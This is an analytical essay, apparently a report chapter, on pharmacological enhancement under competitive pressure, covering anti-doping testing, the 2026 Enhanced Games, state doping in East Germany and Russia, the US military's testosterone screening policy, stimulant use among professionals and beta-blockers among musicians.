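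Anti-doping officials have also used the athlete biological passport since 2009, according to *Health and Performance Challenges in the Era of Human Enhancement*. They track markers in an athlete's blood over time and look for changes that doping could explain, even when they find no drug. They compare each athlete's results with that athlete's own history instead of applying a single limit to everyone, so a cyclist with a natural haematocrit of 42 per cent can no longer raise it to 49 without arousing suspicion.

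Ulrich and colleagues cite research based on the biological passport that put blood doping among elite track and field athletes at about 14 per cent, far above the rate of positive tests. However, Sagoe and colleagues caution that other factors can easily distort its markers and that officials use the passport mainly in endurance sports. A 2011 study by Ashenden and colleagues found that the passport did not flag very small doses of EPO.

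Even so, a passport that only forces athletes to take smaller doses can be useful. If a smaller dose halves the runner's advantage to 0.1, she gains only 5 by doping after paying for the drug, and a 2.5 per cent risk of detection is enough to deter her. If the smaller dose cuts her advantage to 0.05, the drug is no longer worth taking even without a penalty.

There is weak evidence that targeted testing reduces doping. *Doping Prevalence among U.S. Elite Athletes Subject to Drug Testing*, a survey-based study, found no more doping in sports that the US anti-doping agency considers high-risk than in other sports. Athletes in high-risk sports usually face the most tests, so the researchers suggest that targeted testing may have held doping down. Alternatively, the agency's risk categories may have been poor predictors of doping.

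### The Enhanced Games

On 24 May 2026, 42 swimmers, sprinters and weightlifters competed in Las Vegas at the Enhanced Games, which allowed doping. Organisers said 38 of them had taken banned substances under medical supervision, according to *Enhanced Games* (Muller, 2026). Winners received $250,000, and anyone who beat a world record received another $1 million. The company behind the event sells many of the same substances to the public, so it had a commercial reason to want records.

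Only one athlete in 22 events beat a world record. The Greek swimmer Kristian Gkolomeev finished the 50 metres freestyle in 20.81 seconds, 0.07 seconds faster than the official record. Three athletes who said they were clean also won events: Kerley and Tristan Evelyn in the 100 metres sprints, and the swimmer Hunter Armstrong in the 50 metres backstroke. Kerley was serving his ban for missing tests, so his word is not strong evidence. Evelyn and Armstrong told GearJunkie, an outdoor sports website, that they wanted to remain eligible for mainstream competition, which gave them a practical reason not to dope. The penalties for doping in mainstream sport thus affected athletes' choices even at the Las Vegas event, which did not penalise it.

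*Enhanced but not superior* (Azevedo, Coutinho and colleagues, 2026) compared the athletes' results with their previous bests. In 60 performances, the athletes on drugs set 19 personal bests, but on average they were 2.9 per cent worse than their previous best. Swimmers nearly matched their old marks, while sprinters were about 6 per cent slower and none set a personal best. Quillette's *The Enhanced Games* (2026) adds that the sprinters were also significantly slower than in their latest season of normal competition, in 2024 or 2025, so the comparison with their distant peak years does not explain all of the decline.

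These results count against the idea that any athlete on drugs will beat any athlete without them. They are much weaker evidence about how well the drugs work. GearJunkie reports that the athletes took them for about eight weeks, after the conflict in Iran cut short a planned ten-week programme in the United Arab Emirates. Reason's *The Enhanced Games Proved Enhancement Works But Youth Works Better* (2026) gives nine weeks instead of a planned 20. Nobody has published the individual doses. About 40 per cent of the athletes took EPO, which mainly helps endurance, but no race was longer than 100 metres.

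The field was also weak by world standards. Sky Sports' *Enhanced Games* (2026) notes that many competitors had retired or were arguably past their best, and that active athletes risked a ban by taking part. Every sprinter in the 100 metres heats reached the final, according to the Center for Genetics and Society's *Faster, Higher, Stronger?*. Azevedo and colleagues calculate that the athletes on drugs had personal bests about 6 per cent short of the world records on average, while a new record typically improves on the old one by less than 1 per cent. Even a very effective drug would therefore have left most of them short of a world record.

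Gkolomeev's time is also difficult to interpret because he wore a polyurethane swimsuit of a kind that World Aquatics bans. Quillette cites research in which such suits improved elite swimmers' performance by up to 5.5 per cent, and he beat the record by only 0.3 per cent. The suits may also account for some of the other swimmers' personal bests.

Azevedo and colleagues conclude that the drugs did not offset ageing, but they had no comparison group of similar athletes who took nothing. An ageing sprinter who ran 6 per cent below his best might have run 8 per cent below it without the drugs. The clean athletes' wins don't settle whether the drugs work either, because the doping game describes a drug's advantage between equally good rivals, and Kerley, one of those winners, had won a world title in 2022. *After the enhanced games*, a paper on the governance of enhancement in sport, also warns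 against treating the results as evidence that banned drugs are ineffective. It cites studies of individual drugs, which show that anabolic steroids help build muscle and strength.

The next Games may attract better athletes. Armstrong said that eight members of national swimming teams, including world champions and Olympic gold medallists, had asked him how to enter (Stewart, 2026, *Hunter Armstrong On Racing Clean At Enhanced Games*). The company has raised its bonus for beating Usain Bolt's 100 metres record to $10 million for 2027 (*World Record Bonus for Beating Usain Bolt's 100m Sprint*).

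## When states impose enhancement on their own people

An athlete deciding whether to dope has to live with the side effects, which limits how harmful a drug she will accept. A government has less reason to limit the harm when it makes that decision for her, because it benefits from the medal without suffering the side effects.

In the two-player game with a prize of 100, a runner refuses any drug that harms her by more than 20. Suppose instead that a sports ministry in each country makes the decision, and that the drug does 40 worth of damage to the runner's health. Each ministry values a win at 100 and spends only 2 on pills, so it gains 18 by ordering the drug whatever the other does. Both order it, and each country still wins half the time. Each ministry ends up with 48 instead of 50, a difference it would hardly notice, while each runner loses 40. A ministry would hold back only if it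 gave its runner's health at least 45 per cent of the weight she gives it herself.

A state can also drug athletes without their knowledge, so they can't refuse, while running the laboratory that is supposed to catch them, as East Germany did.

### East Germany

Most of the evidence comes from secret files that survived East Germany's collapse in 1990. Werner Franke, a West German cell biologist, and Brigitte Berendonk, a former discus thrower, recovered classified doctoral theses, research reports and sports doctors' reports to the Stasi, the secret police. Their paper *Hormonal Doping and Androgenization of Athletes* (1997) describes the programme. Doctors gave steroids to men from 1966 and to women from 1968. In 1974 the ruling party's commission for elite sport, under the sports chief Manfred Ewald, brought the work under central control as State Plan 14.25. Manfred Höppner, a senior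 official in the state's sports medical service, supervised distribution of the drugs, and researchers in Leipzig studied how best to use them.

The main drug was Oral-Turinabol, a steroid tablet made by the state-owned company Jenapharm. Franke and Berendonk found that several thousand athletes a year received such hormones, including minors of both sexes. Coaches often described the tablets as vitamins. The shot-putter Andreas Krieger, who competed as Heidi Krieger before his transition, received about 2,600 milligrams of Oral-Turinabol in 1986, an average of 7 milligrams a day. Some athletes also received experimental steroids that no regulator had approved.

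In a 1977 report to the Stasi, Höppner listed what athletes had gained over four years with the help of steroids. Women had added 4.5 to 5 metres in the shot put and men 2.5 to 4 metres, and women had cut 4 to 5 seconds from their 400-metre times. Gains this large help explain why the programme concentrated on women and girls, whose bodies make little testosterone. But Höppner was reporting on his own programme and had no comparison group, and some of the athletes were teenagers, who would have improved a good deal in four years anyway. The Olympic results are still consistent with a large effect. East German women won none of the swimming titles in 1972 and 11 out of 13 in 1976.

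Officials kept the risk of detection low by testing athletes at a laboratory in Kreischa, near Dresden, before they travelled abroad. Anyone whose sample was still positive stayed at home on the pretext of injury or illness. In the doping game, a 7.5 per cent chance of being caught was enough to deter a runner, but a state that tests its own athletes first can push the chance well below that.

Doctors recorded the harm as it happened. Women developed deep voices, body hair and disorders of the reproductive organs, some of them permanent, and athletes of both sexes suffered liver damage. In 2000 a Berlin court convicted Ewald and Höppner as accessories to causing bodily harm to 20 female athletes. They received suspended sentences of 22 and 18 months. Under a 2002 law, the German government paid 194 former athletes about €10,400 each, and a second law in 2016 offered €10,500 to others.

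People still argue over who counts as a victim. Children whose coaches lied to them clearly do, but some adult athletes knew roughly what they were taking and wanted it. Franke himself later criticised campaigners for blurring the difference between these groups. The files are better evidence of what doctors handed out than of what each athlete understood.

### Russia

Russian officials concentrated on hiding drug use, and many of the athletes knew about it. In 2016, Grigory Rodchenkov, who had run Moscow's anti-doping laboratory, told *The New York Times* how the system worked. The World Anti-Doping Agency (WADA) then commissioned the Canadian law professor Richard McLaren to investigate, and he published two reports that year. When the laboratory found a positive sample, staff told the sports ministry, and a deputy minister decided whether to protect the athlete. If he chose to, the laboratory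 reported the sample as negative. McLaren counted 643 positive results hidden this way between 2012 and 2015.

This was not possible at the 2014 Winter Olympics in Sochi, because foreign experts were working in the laboratory. Protected athletes had therefore supplied clean urine months earlier, and officials had frozen it. At night, staff passed the athletes' Olympic samples through a hole in the laboratory wall to the room next door. Officers of the FSB, the Russian security service, had found a way to open the supposedly tamper-proof bottles, and by morning the bottles held the clean urine instead. McLaren's evidence included scratches inside the caps and two samples from female ice hockey players that contained male DNA. He concluded that more than 1,000 athletes in over 30 sports had taken part in or benefited from the concealment.

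His figure is not a count of 1,000 proven doping cases. WADA agreed in 2017 to close 95 of the first 96 cases for lack of evidence. In 2018 the Court of Arbitration for Sport, the highest court in sport, cleared 28 of 39 Russians who had appealed against their Sochi sanctions, because the evidence against them individually was too weak. Russia's government has admitted failures in its anti-doping system but denies that the state ran a doping programme. An Olympic inquiry confirmed the manipulation but found no independent documents showing that the top of the state had known.

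The penalties mainly stopped Russians from competing under their flag, and they competed as neutrals at the 2018 Winter Olympics. WADA found that someone had altered the Moscow laboratory's data before Russia handed it over in 2019, and imposed four years of sanctions. The Court of Arbitration for Sport cut these to two years, and they expired in December 2022. WADA declared Russia's anti-doping agency non-compliant again in 2023 because of a national sports law, but the agency disputed the finding. Russians also competed as neutrals at the 2026 Winter Olympics, but that restriction was for the invasion of Ukraine.

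It is also less clear that the Russian state forced anyone to dope. Protection may have been enough to persuade many athletes. But an earlier WADA commission reported in 2015 that some athletes who refused to dope were told they would lose their place on the national team.

### Did rival states copy one another?

The desire to beat other countries is easy to document. East Germany competed with West Germany for diplomatic recognition for years, and in 1969 its leaders withdrew support from sports such as basketball, which cost a lot and won few medals. The 1972 Munich Games were the first Summer Olympics at which its team had its own flag and anthem. In Russia, according to McLaren, the system developed after the 2010 Winter Olympics in Vancouver, where the team won only three gold medals.

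A state may dope its athletes because it expects rivals to dope theirs, and not only because it wants to win. The clearest evidence of this motive is a 1983 Soviet document that *The New York Times* described in 2016. It recommended steroid injections for Soviet track and field athletes before the Los Angeles Olympics, partly on the ground that their main opponents would be using them. The Soviet Union then boycotted those Games.

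Doctors also copied doping practices from Cold War rivals without any government ordering it. John Ziegler, a doctor with the American weightlifting team, said he learned about Soviet testosterone use at the 1954 world championships, and he later gave steroids to American lifters. Historians in Berlin and Münster reported in 2013 that a West German federal institute had paid for research on steroids and testosterone from the 1970s. German scholars disagree about whether this counts as state doping. West German doctors and coaches seem to have acted mostly on their own initiative, and no surviving West German plan resembles East Germany's State Plan 14.25.

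There is good evidence that rivals copied the drugs, but weaker evidence that they copied the practice of forcing people to take them. Secrecy may be one reason. A government can't easily copy a programme it can't see, although suspecting a rival is enough to make it look for drugs of its own.

### Testosterone in the US military

The United States began a much milder programme in May 2026, when Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth signed the Department of War's *Warfighter Performance Optimization* (2026). In the memorandum, he complained that the Pentagon maintained its weapons more rigorously than its troops. Soldiers were to receive the same evaluation, maintenance and "optimization" as other military assets, and commanders were to be responsible for their teams' fitness and mental sharpness.

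On 15 July he made testosterone part of this. His order, the Department of War's *Health and Human Performance Optimization to Enhance Military Readiness* (2026), required annual screening for testosterone deficiency for all active-duty and reserve personnel aged 30 or over, and let younger troops request it. The order does not specify whether treatment is voluntary, but Hegseth told troops in a video that it was "entirely your choice", according to U.S. Medicine's *Hegseth Said Warfighter Performance Will Be Optimized*. He also spoke of a sacred duty to maintain the military's advantage, so rivalry is plainly part of the motive. But neither memorandum mentions a foreign army that gives its soldiers testosterone, so the policy looks more like a general effort to stay ahead than a response to another country's programme.

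Hegseth said the initiative was "not about artificial enhancement" but about restoring natural capabilities, Toropin and Perrone (2026) reported for the Associated Press in *Hegseth announces new policy to test troops for low testosterone*. That is true for men with a real testosterone deficiency, but they seem to be rare. Army researchers reviewed the records of 2.8 million active-duty servicemen and found that only 0.43 per cent had been diagnosed with one, according to Merryman (2026), in *The Pentagon Wants to ‘Optimize’ Service Members*.

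Low testosterone readings are far more common than diagnoses. KSL's *Low T?* (2026) reports a survey of 479 soldiers at five army bases, in which about a quarter had a single morning reading below the usual threshold of 300 nanograms per decilitre. Among those aged 30 or over, it was almost a third. Some of the gap may be undiagnosed illness, but much of it probably isn't, because levels fluctuate and a diagnosis also requires symptoms. Jason Goldman, a former president of the American College of Physicians, cited a study in which up to 40 per cent of men had low readings but fewer than 2 per cent also had symptoms.

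Hard training also lowers testosterone. The Defense Health Agency's *Clinical Guidance for Health and Human Performance Optimization* (2026) notes that the level usually recovers within four to seven days of proper food, sleep and rest. A soldier tested at the end of a gruelling exercise might therefore start long-term treatment for low testosterone that a week off would have corrected.

Five Democratic senators wrote to Hegseth two days after the order. They complained that the Pentagon had offered no evidence that screening would improve readiness or health, and asked how screening fitted with the military's efforts against illicit hormone use (Office of Senator Blumenthal, 2026). Those efforts had grown after a Navy SEAL candidate died in 2022 and investigators found testosterone among his possessions. The Navy had since started testing its special forces for the kind of drug Hegseth was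 now offering.

Physicians objected mainly to screening men without symptoms. The Endocrine Society, a professional body of hormone specialists, considers the evidence for such screening insufficient. U.S. Medicine's *Does the Risk Outweigh the Benefit?* describes a trial of 50 men who exercised severely on short rations. Those who received testosterone gained lean body mass, but their leg muscles lost as much performance as everyone else's. The harm to fertility is better established. In two World Health Organization studies, between 65 and 98 per cent of men had no measurable sperm after six months on the hormone. Most men recover after stopping, though it can take up to two years. A trial of 5,246 men found no increase in heart attacks or strokes, but it did find more blood clots in the lungs.

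On 2 September, the Pentagon's medical staff issued clinical guidance for carrying out the order, then took it down within days. A spokesperson told Scientific American that the removal was temporary and that interim guidance remained in effect (*Pentagon pauses controversial testosterone policy guidelines*, 2026), so the screening requirement never lapsed. The final version, released on 17 September, covers only men, while a guideline for women is still under review.

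The final guideline is fairly cautious. In *Testosterone Deficiency in the Male Service Member*, Kronstedt, Lipshultz and colleagues (2026) require two low morning readings on separate days plus symptoms, or a low level of the hormone's unbound form plus symptoms. They tell doctors not to test anyone within 30 days of extreme training or sleep deprivation, which deals with the problem of the exhausted soldier. They also concede that the evidence does not support testosterone as a way to improve energy, physical function or cognition, according to Associated Press' *The Pentagon is moving forward with mandatory testosterone testing* (2026). Those are more or less the things for which Hegseth wanted it. (Whether the hormone changes how people take risks is a separate question, which researchers have studied mostly in finance.)

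The treatment may even make a soldier harder to deploy. His dose can take six months to stabilise. If he injects the hormone, he also needs a reliable supply of a controlled drug that must be stored at room temperature, wherever the army sends him.

### How voluntary is an offer from above?

An American soldier can refuse testosterone, unlike an East German girl who thought she was taking vitamins. But he makes that choice within an organisation that decides his next posting. *Informed Consent* (2026), from Harvard's Petrie-Flom Center for health law, calls this structural coercion. The soldier can feel pressure without being threatened, because he knows that fitness affects promotion, that his superiors have publicly linked testosterone to readiness, and that other soldiers may have agreed to take it.

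The May memorandum adds to this pressure. If a captain is responsible for his team's performance and believes the drug helps, he has a reason to encourage it and to wonder about the commitment of those who decline, even if he regards the choice as theirs. The senators asked Hegseth whether refusal would carry any medical or career penalty, and how he would prevent coercion in practice. A written ban on penalties would help, but it would not change a commander's private opinion of who is serious about the job. Keeping the treatment decision between soldier and doctor would probably help more.

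Consent also depends on what the soldier understands before he starts. The withdrawn guidance covered this in one line, telling doctors to document counselling "as appropriate". The final guideline includes a consent form. AACE, an association of clinical endocrinologists, had asked for a thorough discussion of long-term effects and of any wish to have children. Understanding the treatment matters more here than for most drugs because the decision is hard to reverse. Ravi Iyengar, an endocrinologist quoted in *As Hegseth pursues a 'High-T' military, here's what to know* (Czopek, 2026), says the body stops making its own testosterone when it gets the hormone from outside. A man who agrees at 31 to please a commander may still need the drug long after both have left the army, and The Intercept (2026) points out that the Department of Veterans Affairs could end up paying for his care.

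It is too early to tell how much pressure soldiers feel. The best evidence would come from comparing units. If men with similar readings and symptoms accept treatment far more often in elite units than in supply depots, either ambition or the chain of command is influencing what should be a medical decision. If the rates are about the same, the offer is probably as voluntary as Hegseth promised.

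### Who takes the drug and who decides

The American programme is morally different in kind from the East German one. Its doctors publish their guidelines, warn of side effects and treat adults who can refuse, and senators and journalists can criticise it openly. East Germany secretly gave children unapproved steroids. Russia falls somewhere between the two. Its athletes often knew what they were taking but could lose their careers by refusing, and its officials lied to the rest of the world more than to the athletes.

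In all three countries, though, officials applied the policy to other people's bodies, not their own. Ewald did not take Oral-Turinabol to help him run East German sport. Hegseth's order covers generals as well as sergeants, but it does not cover Hegseth, who is a civilian. The Soviet, East German and Russian officials were trying to improve their subordinates' performance, and as far as the records show, they never considered that they might need to improve themselves.

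This limits what we can learn from the cases about leaders who might harden their own characters. The cases show that officials under competitive pressure will accept serious harm to other people, as the game predicts. A leader considering a drug for himself is in the position of the athlete rather than the ministry. He may well be more careful, because he would suffer the insomnia or infertility himself.

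## Stimulant and modafinil use among professionals

In 2024, the *Wall Street Journal* interviewed more than 50 current and former investment bankers and found that prescriptions for ADHD drugs such as Adderall, a brand of amphetamine, had become commonplace in the two lowest ranks, according to *Tedious work, competition at Wall Street lead to ADHD drug use* (Lin, 2024). Nobody orders junior bankers to take these drugs, but they work long, tedious hours and compete fiercely for the better-paid jobs above them. Either could explain the drug use. A banker who takes a stimulant to finish a spreadsheet at three in the morning might do so even if she had no rivals, and then shorter hours would solve the problem. Shorter hours may not help much if she takes it because the analyst at the next desk does.

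### How common is it?

Interviews can't show how many people use these drugs, but the best surveys suggest that few do. In *Effort–Reward Imbalance at Work and Prescription Drug Misuse*, Sattler and von dem Knesebeck (2022) report that only 2.6 per cent of a random sample of 11,197 employees in Germany had taken a prescription drug in the past year to support their mental performance without a medical reason. That figure includes antidepressants, beta-blockers and dementia drugs, so the share who took stimulants or modafinil must be lower. But almost a quarter of the users had taken something at least 40 times. *Associations Between the Big Five Personality Traits and the Non-Medical Use* reports that nearly 3 per cent of another random sample, of more than 6,000 German employees, had ever used prescription drugs in this way.

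Polls of particular professions give much higher figures. In 2008 the journal *Nature* asked its readers about Ritalin, modafinil and beta-blockers, and one in five of the 1,400 who replied had used at least one of them to help their concentration or memory. *Pharmacological Neuroenhancement in the Field of Economics* (Dietz, Soyka and Franke, 2016) reports a similar poll of readers of the German business newspaper *Handelsblatt*, held in December 2014. Of 954 managers, employees, freelancers and economics students, 19 per cent had used a prescription or illicit drug for enhancement at some point. But this total includes cocaine, ecstasy and antidepressants, and only 5.1 per cent had used Ritalin and 2.3 per cent modafinil. Both polls were open to any reader who chose to answer, and people who have used these drugs are probably more likely to do so.

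Elizabeth Bowman and her colleagues surveyed 157 people in Australian financial services about perceived drug use in the industry, so that nobody would have to admit to their own (University of Melbourne, *Use of pharmaceutical cognitive enhancers in the Australian financial services industry*). Two out of three in capital markets and trading reported drug use at work, as did more than half of those in commercial banking, according to Klement (2020), in *High finance*. Asking about perceived use makes people more willing to answer, but many colleagues can report the same user. If one trader in 20 took something and every trader knew the habits of 20 colleagues, about 64 per cent of traders would know at least one user.

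Researchers have studied students far more than lawyers or software engineers, and even the figures for students vary widely. *Professionals’ attitudes towards the use of cognitive enhancers in academic settings* cites estimates of lifetime use at universities from 1.2 to 34 per cent. *Neuroenhancement as Instrumental Drug Use* cites a report from as early as 1966 in which 44 per cent of 208 American medical students had taken amphetamine. The benefit they mentioned most often was less fatigue.

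### The surgeons' survey

People may hide drug use even on an anonymous form. Franke, Bagusat and colleagues (2013), in *Use of illicit and prescription drugs for cognitive or mood enhancement*, tested how much this matters among surgeons at five German conferences in 2011. When the questionnaire asked directly, 8.9 per cent admitted taking a prescription or illicit drug to improve their thinking without a medical need. It also included the question using the randomised response technique, which Ulrich and colleagues used on athletes that year. In this technique, a birthday known only to the respondent determines whether they answer the question about drugs or a harmless one.

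Of 1,105 surgeons, 328 said yes. After correcting for yes answers to the harmless question, an estimated 19.9 per cent had used a drug, more than twice the figure from the ordinary questionnaire. *A survey of substance use for cognitive enhancement by university students*, a Dutch paper, reports a wider gap among German students, with a direct estimate below 1 per cent and a randomised estimate of 20 per cent.

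The protected figure may not be accurate. The harmless question adds noise, so the estimate for surgeons could plausibly lie anywhere from 15.9 to 23.9 per cent. The estimate also assumes that everyone followed the instructions. If 27 per cent of the surgeons had ignored the birthday instruction and ticked a box at random, a true rate of 8.9 per cent would have looked like 19.9 per cent. This is plausible, because an average of 29 per cent of participants broke the rules in the doping surveys where researchers checked. Only about a third of the surgeons returned the form. The true rate seems likely to lie between the two estimates.

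Both figures also count any use over a lifetime. On the ordinary questionnaire, 3 per cent of surgeons had used a drug in the past year and fewer than 1 per cent in the past week. The average user had started at 24, while the average respondent was 43, so much of this use probably took place at medical school. Modafinil may be an exception, since its users had started at about 36, but there were only 21 of them.

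Surgeons who felt more pressure to perform at work were more likely to have used drugs. Franke and colleagues express this as an odds ratio. The odds are the number of users for each non-user, and each step up a six-point scale of pressure multiplied them by about 1.3. One step would thus turn a rate of 9 per cent into a rate of between 11 and 12 per cent. Each step up in income bracket multiplied the odds by 1.3 or 1.4. (The paper's abstract and its table give slightly different values for both.)

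Franke and colleagues do not conclude that pressure drives surgeons to drugs. The surgeons rated the pressure they felt in 2011, but many had first taken a drug years earlier. Ambition could explain the whole pattern, if ambitious people both seek out demanding, well-paid posts and are more willing to take a pill. Neither working hours nor surgeons' views of their own career prospects had a significant link with drug use, which weakens the case for blaming overwork or the race for promotion.

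### Did use almost triple in two years?

News reports often state that use of "smart drugs" rose from 5 per cent in 2015 to 14 per cent in 2017. The figures come from Larissa Maier and her colleagues' analysis of 15 countries in the Global Drug Survey, an annual online questionnaire. According to Scientific American's *Use of “Smart Drugs” on the Rise*, the rate rose from 5 to 23 per cent in the United Kingdom and from 20 to nearly 30 per cent in the United States.

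Respondents chose to take part in the drug survey, and the 29,758 who answered in 2017 were a different group from the 79,640 who answered in 2015. If casual respondents dropped out and enthusiasts stayed, the percentage reporting use would rise without anyone changing their habits. Maier accepted that her respondents were more interested in drugs than the general population, but said studies of the general population find similar rates.

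She has a point about Germany. Her survey put the use of prescription drugs there at 3 per cent in 2017, close to the 2.6 per cent that Sattler and von dem Knesebeck later found in their random sample. An earlier German study of about 6,000 people, which Dietz and colleagues summarise, found that 1.5 per cent had used prescription drugs for enhancement in the past year. Use in Germany may therefore have grown, though the surveys asked somewhat different questions. But these figures are far below 14 per cent, which also counts illegal stimulants such as cocaine, and they don't support the claim that one worker in seven takes smart drugs.

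### Tiredness and workload

Tiredness is the reason people give most often. In the *Handelsblatt* poll, 72 per cent of those who had used prescription or illicit drugs cited it, and 61 per cent cited stress or pressure to perform. Among those who used coffee and other legal products, 79 per cent cited tiredness but only 42 per cent cited pressure. Tiredness did not predict prescription or illicit drug use, but pressure to perform and deadlines did, each multiplying the odds by about 1.8. Working hours made no significant difference.

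The wish to appear confident was more strongly linked to drug use (odds ratio 2.7), and 29 per cent of the drug users gave it as a reason. Some of these people seem to have wanted to change how they felt or came across, which is closer to emotional self-enhancement than staying awake is.

Sattler and von dem Knesebeck avoided one weakness of these polls by asking about work first and about drugs a year later. Overcommitment predicted drug use, but a heavy workload by itself did not. They measured overcommitment with statements such as "Those closest to me say that I sacrifice too much for my job". Greater effort at work was associated with more drug use among highly overcommitted employees and with less among the least committed. Presumably, people who don't care much about their jobs respond to a heavy workload by leaving some of the work undone.

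A newer German study of 7,705 workers, *Using an Adapted Job Demands–Resources Model* (2026), links the two explanations. Certain job demands increased stress, which in turn was associated with the use of legal and prescription enhancers. So workload probably matters, but mainly for people who find it stressful.

### Fear of falling behind

A survey of Israeli doctors who sat their written specialist exam in 2017 gives more direct evidence of rivalry than reports of pressure to perform, which can come from a boss, a client or one's own conscience. *Cognitive enhancement drug use among resident physicians* (Rubin-Kahana, Rubin-Kahana and colleagues, 2020) reports that 28 per cent of respondents had taken ADHD drugs or modafinil, about three quarters of them without a relevant diagnosis. Non-medical use was more common among doctors who feared failing the exam and among those who believed that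 over 30 per cent of the other candidates were using such drugs. Doctors who called themselves competitive were less likely to use them. The researchers conclude that fear of being left behind, rather than the desire to succeed, influenced use.

Users' belief that other candidates take the drugs may be a result of their own use, so it isn't clear evidence that competition in hospitals drives people to take them. Users may meet other users, or find it comforting to think that everyone does it. HECAOD's *Normative influences on the nonmedical use of prescription stimulants among college students* reports that 959 American students surveyed thought 44 per cent of students had misused stimulants in the past year, when 23 per cent had. Those who misused them overestimated the most. Nearly half of the users in the Global Drug Survey got their drugs from friends, which gave them reason to think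 that others used them too.

An experiment can separate cause from effect here. In *Evaluating the drivers of and obstacles to the willingness to use cognitive enhancement drugs* (2014), Sattler, Mehlkop and colleagues gave 2,877 German students a story about a student preparing for an exam, and randomly varied how many of her friends took a memory drug. Willingness to take the drug in her place was about 29 per cent higher if half of the friends used it than if none did, and 32 per cent higher if all did. The effect is small in absolute terms, because average willingness was about 1 on a scale from 0 to 9, and 65 per cent of the students refused outright. Strong disapproval from others lowered willingness by about as much. Students anxious about tests were more willing, while an appetite for risk made no difference, which fits the Israeli result.

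Even this experiment does not isolate rivalry, because seeing friends take a drug without coming to harm is also evidence that it is safe and socially acceptable. Among working adults, Huber, Sattler and Mehlkop (2022), in *Mechanisms of Perceived Social Norms*, found that moral acceptability and expected benefits explained part of the link between what people thought others did and their own willingness to take a drug. To test for rivalry alone, researchers would need to compare an exam with a fixed pass mark to one that admits only the top ten candidates.

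Comparing colleges by selectivity is a rough substitute for that comparison. Sean McCabe and colleagues surveyed 10,904 students at 119 American colleges in 2001 and found more non-medical stimulant use where admission was more competitive. But within colleges, users tended to have lower grades, so they may have been trying to catch up more than to get ahead. Selective colleges also differ from others in wealth and in how many students have a prescription to share.

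When researchers ask about pressure directly, many people deny feeling any. In 2024 a British medical school invited about 2,000 students to answer questions about modafinil, and most who replied said they would not feel pressured to take it if their peers did. Only 33 students replied, though, so their answers are weak evidence about the rest. People may also dislike admitting that others influence them.

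Senior bankers have been franker about their fears. Michel's *Embodying the Market* (2023) draws on 17 years of research inside Wall Street banks. eFinancialCareers' *Do you see anyone here older than their 30s?* describes her later work, in which a director told her that "we all can be fired the next minute". Another banker said that hormones could change a person's temperament as well as their stamina, making them the ideal candidate for whatever job came up. He meant changing his character to suit the market, which hardly any of the stimulant users in these surveys mention. A few interviews cannot show how many bankers think like him.

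### Could a surgeon have a duty to take a drug?

Surgeons and pilots may face a different kind of pressure, because other people's lives depend on how alert they are. A surgeon already has to take reasonable precautions, such as washing her hands and wearing glasses if she needs them. Suppose a pill made her less likely to make a mistake at four in the morning and had no significant side effects. If she refused it, she would expose her patient to a danger she could easily have avoided. The same reasoning applies to a pilot with 200 passengers. It does not depend on rivalry, because the pill would protect patients and passengers even if every surgeon and pilot took it.

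One objection is that no such pill exists. Stimulants and modafinil can reduce the effects of lost sleep, but Franke and colleagues warn that stimulants can be addictive and can lead users to overestimate their own abilities, which in a surgeon could endanger patients.

Even a safe pill would not settle whether surgeons have a duty to take it, because a hospital can also protect patients by sending in a surgeon who has slept. Aviation regulators take this approach by limiting pilots' hours. A duty to take the pill would let the hospital keep its rota and put the burden on the surgeon's body. Managers might then lengthen shifts until medicated surgeons were as tired as unmedicated ones had been, leaving patients no safer than before.

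Some would add that nobody should have to take a drug for an employer, though many hospitals require surgeons to be vaccinated against hepatitis B. But that vaccine takes only a few injections and doesn't affect the mind, whereas a surgeon would need a stimulant or modafinil on every long shift.

Patients might not want doctors to have a duty to take enhancement drugs. Sattler, Cecchini and Dubljević (2026), in *Understanding Public Perspectives in Germany Towards Illegal Stimulant Use for Neurocognitive Enhancement*, found that people considered it morally problematic for doctors to use illegal stimulants, and that this judgement made them less willing to be treated by those doctors. They might object less to a legal, prescribed drug.

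The case for a duty to take stimulants or modafinil is strongest when no rested colleague can take over, as after an earthquake or halfway across an ocean. In those circumstances, a surgeon who refused a truly safe pill would need a good reason. The duty is limited to emergencies, and a hospital that invoked it regularly would have too few surgeons.

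## Beta-blockers among musicians and the reluctance to change one's character

People who take stimulants at work mostly want to stay awake or concentrate. Musicians who take beta-blockers are more like an executive who wants to feel less hesitation, because they want to stop fear from spoiling their playing. But beta-blockers suppress the physical effects of an emotion and leave most of the emotion in place.

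### How the drug steadies a player

Adrenaline makes a nervous violinist's heart pound. It also acts on her muscles, strengthening the slight tremor that everybody has. A tremor too small to notice in daily life can make a bow bounce on the string. Propranolol blocks adrenaline's effects on both the heart and the muscles, so the pounding and shaking largely stop.

*Stage fright in musicians* (1982) illustrates how nerves can harm playing. The researchers recorded string players performing fast runs, trills and vibrato. In front of an audience, those who had taken only a placebo played with measurably poorer technique.

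Beta-blockers do less for the mental symptoms of anxiety than for the physical ones. *Examining a Group Acceptance and Commitment Therapy Intervention for Music Performance Anxiety* notes that they are likely to be of limited benefit to musicians whose anxiety is mainly mental or emotional. For *Musical Performance and Biomedical Human Enhancement*, Saltzstein (2026) interviewed 15 professional woodwind players in the United States. One who had given up the drug told her that it made you feel flat while "you still *are* nervous". Other musicians may feel calmer once the drug steadies their hands and heartbeat, because they no longer have those symptoms to worry about.

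### Does it improve the playing?

In *Effect of Oxprenolol on Stage-Fright in Musicians* (1977), James, Griffith and colleagues gave 24 musicians 40 milligrams of the beta-blocker oxprenolol on one occasion and a placebo on another. Neither the players nor the two professional assessors knew which one the musicians had taken. The assessors judged that the musicians played better on the drug. The most nervous musicians improved most, and the effect was greatest at the first performance, when the situation was new to them.

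The American surgeon Charles Brantigan and his colleagues then ran two double-blind trials of propranolol with 29 people. Experienced music critics rated the playing significantly better on the drug, which also cured the players' dry mouths. The researchers also tested terbutaline, an asthma drug that stimulates beta receptors instead of blocking them, and it made stage fright worse. These opposite effects are good evidence that the receptors matter.

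The dose for a performance is small. *Propranolol versus Other Selected Drugs*, a medical review, suggests 40 milligrams of propranolol an hour beforehand, and The New York Times reported on a violist who won an orchestral audition after taking only 10 milligrams. High doses can impair playing, and researchers have warned singers against beta-blockers because the drugs affect breathing.

These trials were small, and the musicians in them were not competing for a job. We cannot infer from a critic's higher average marks how much the drug raises a player's chance of winning an audition, which is the number that matters in the doping game.

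### How many musicians take it?

The best-known figures come from the International Conference of Symphony and Opera Musicians (ICSOM), which represents players in the larger American orchestras. In its 1987 survey of about 2,000 players, 27 per cent had used beta-blockers for stage fright. ICSOM's *The 2015 Musicians Health Survey Results* (2017) reports that 70 per cent had tried them.

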